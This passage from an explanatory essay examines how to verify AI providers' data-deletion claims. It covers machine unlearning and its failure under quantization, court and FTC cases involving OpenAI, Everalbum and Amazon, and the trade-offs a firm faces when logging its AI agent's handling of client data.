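### Can a model forget?

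If a provider has trained a model on a client's folder, deleting the files does not change the model. The provider could remove the folder from the training data and train again from the beginning, but this is extremely expensive for a large model. Unlearning methods instead adjust the existing model so that it behaves as if it had never seen the data.

To test unlearning, researchers ask the model about the removed material, check whether it still predicts that material unusually well, and confirm that its other abilities are intact. Ideally, they also compare it with a model trained without the data. These tests can show that unlearning failed. For example, if the model still names the headteacher when asked about the dispute at the village school, the provider's claim is probably false, unless the model could have learned her name from newspaper reports.

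Passing the tests shows only that those questions no longer bring out the information. *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization* (2025) demonstrated this by storing the parameters of supposedly unlearned models less precisely, a routine way to save memory. For unlearning methods designed to preserve a model's other abilities, this raised the share of supposedly forgotten knowledge that models retained from 21% to 83% on average. Unlearning had apparently changed the parameters so little that rounding them undid most of its effect. An auditor should therefore test every version the provider runs, including compressed ones, and try further training, which can also bring back removed knowledge.

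*On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning* (Thudi et al., 2022) showed that training on different sets of data can produce essentially the same parameters. A model's parameters therefore can't prove that a certain document played no part in its training, and an auditor has to examine how the company produced them. Remote attestation could in principle help with this too, if the hardware measured the training program and the list of files that it read. This would show that one training run didn't use the client's folder, but not that the company hadn't trained another model on it.

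### When courts and regulators examined the promises

A court can require a company to keep data that the company's own policy says it will delete. The New York Times and other publishers are suing OpenAI over its use of their articles. In May 2025, a judge ordered OpenAI to preserve ChatGPT's output, including conversations that users had deleted, because the plaintiffs feared losing evidence. OpenAI objected that this broke its privacy commitments to users. The order covered most consumer accounts and API customers, but not ChatGPT Enterprise or customers with zero data retention. OpenAI's obligation to keep new conversations ended on 26 September 2025.

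For more than four months, users who pressed "delete" could not rely on the usual 30-day limit. The policy wasn't false, because it allowed for legal exceptions, but users could not have told from their accounts that the exception applied. In November 2025 the court also ordered OpenAI to give the plaintiffs 20 million conversations with identifying details removed, and a second judge upheld the order in January 2026. A law firm might reasonably conclude that only data the provider never stored is safe from such an order.

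In January 2021, the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) alleged that Everalbum, a photo storage company, had falsely promised users that it would delete their pictures if they deactivated their accounts. According to the complaint, the company kept the pictures indefinitely until at least October 2019. The settlement required Everalbum to delete them, along with the face recognition models it had developed from users' photos.

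In 2023, Amazon agreed to pay $25 million over its voice assistant Alexa. The FTC alleged that when parents asked Amazon to delete their children's recordings, it failed to remove the written transcripts from all its databases. Amazon denied breaking the law. If the allegation was correct, a record that a recording was deleted could have been accurate while its transcript remained in another database.

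Both companies settled, so no court tested the allegations. The cases still suggest that an investigator with legal powers can refute a deletion claim by finding a surviving copy. Proving that a company has deleted everything is no easier for a regulator than for anyone else. Everalbum's order required the company to swear, under penalty of perjury, that it had deleted the pictures. This made lying riskier, but the FTC was still relying on the company's word.

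### Logs that hold the data they protect

The judge's order in the ChatGPT case preserved evidence for the publishers by requiring OpenAI to keep conversations that users wanted deleted. A firm that logs its agent's work faces a similar conflict on a smaller scale, because the log duplicates client data that an intruder could steal. The firm can reduce this risk in several ways, but each makes some checks impossible.

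| Measure | What an auditor can still check | What she can no longer check |
|---|---|---|
| Hashed entries | Whether a file she already has is the one the agent sent | What a missing file contained |
| Redacted entries | Which actions the agent took, and in what order | Whether the removed details were confidential |
| Narrow scope | Claims that the firm planned for | Claims that nobody foresaw |
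| Short retention | Recent tasks, in full | Complaints that arrive after deletion |
| Restricted access | Everything, on the firm's premises | Anything she wants to take away or show to others |

Hashing protects long documents much better than short entries. There are about a billion possible British mobile numbers, and a computer that tries ten million a second can hash them all in 100 seconds and find the one that matches a given hash. The firm can prevent this by mixing a secret key into each hash, but then it has to give the auditor the key or compute the hashes for her.

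Redaction can miss details such as the headteacher's job and village. If the same program redacted both the log and the agent's emails, it would miss the same details in both, and the auditor might take the log as proof that the emails were anonymous.

Keeping narrow records becomes a problem when a new question comes up. A firm that records only the recipient and the attachment's hash can test its claim about approved emails. But if it later learns that agents sometimes put client details into web searches, it will have no record of those searches.

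If the firm keeps text only briefly, it can keep hashes of the text for longer. If a client complains a year later and still has her copy of a document, the auditor could check whether its hash appears in the log.

Keeping the full text but restricting access to it preserves the most evidence. The firm could store the text in a separate system, require two people to open it, and record each time they do. The auditor can then read whatever she needs, but readers of her report have to trust her. A court could also order the firm to hand over the text, as one ordered OpenAI to do.

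Apple's Private Cloud Compute servers don't keep requests, so an investigator who suspected that a model had mishandled somebody's data would find no transcript there. A law firm that used such a service would need to keep its own evidence about its agent, and would take on the risk of storing that data, which the provider had avoided.

I would combine the measures, keeping the full text under restricted access long enough to cover most complaints, and the keyed hashes for longer. The period should depend on how soon clients usually notice a problem, which may be days for a misdirected email but could be years for a leaked medical detail.

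The headteacher might also ask the firm to erase everything it holds on her, including the log entries that could show whether the agent exposed her data. European data protection law lets an organisation refuse erasure where it needs the data to establish, exercise or defend legal claims. The firm could seal her entries until the deadline for a claim has passed, but it should tell her it has kept them, because saying it had deleted everything would be false.
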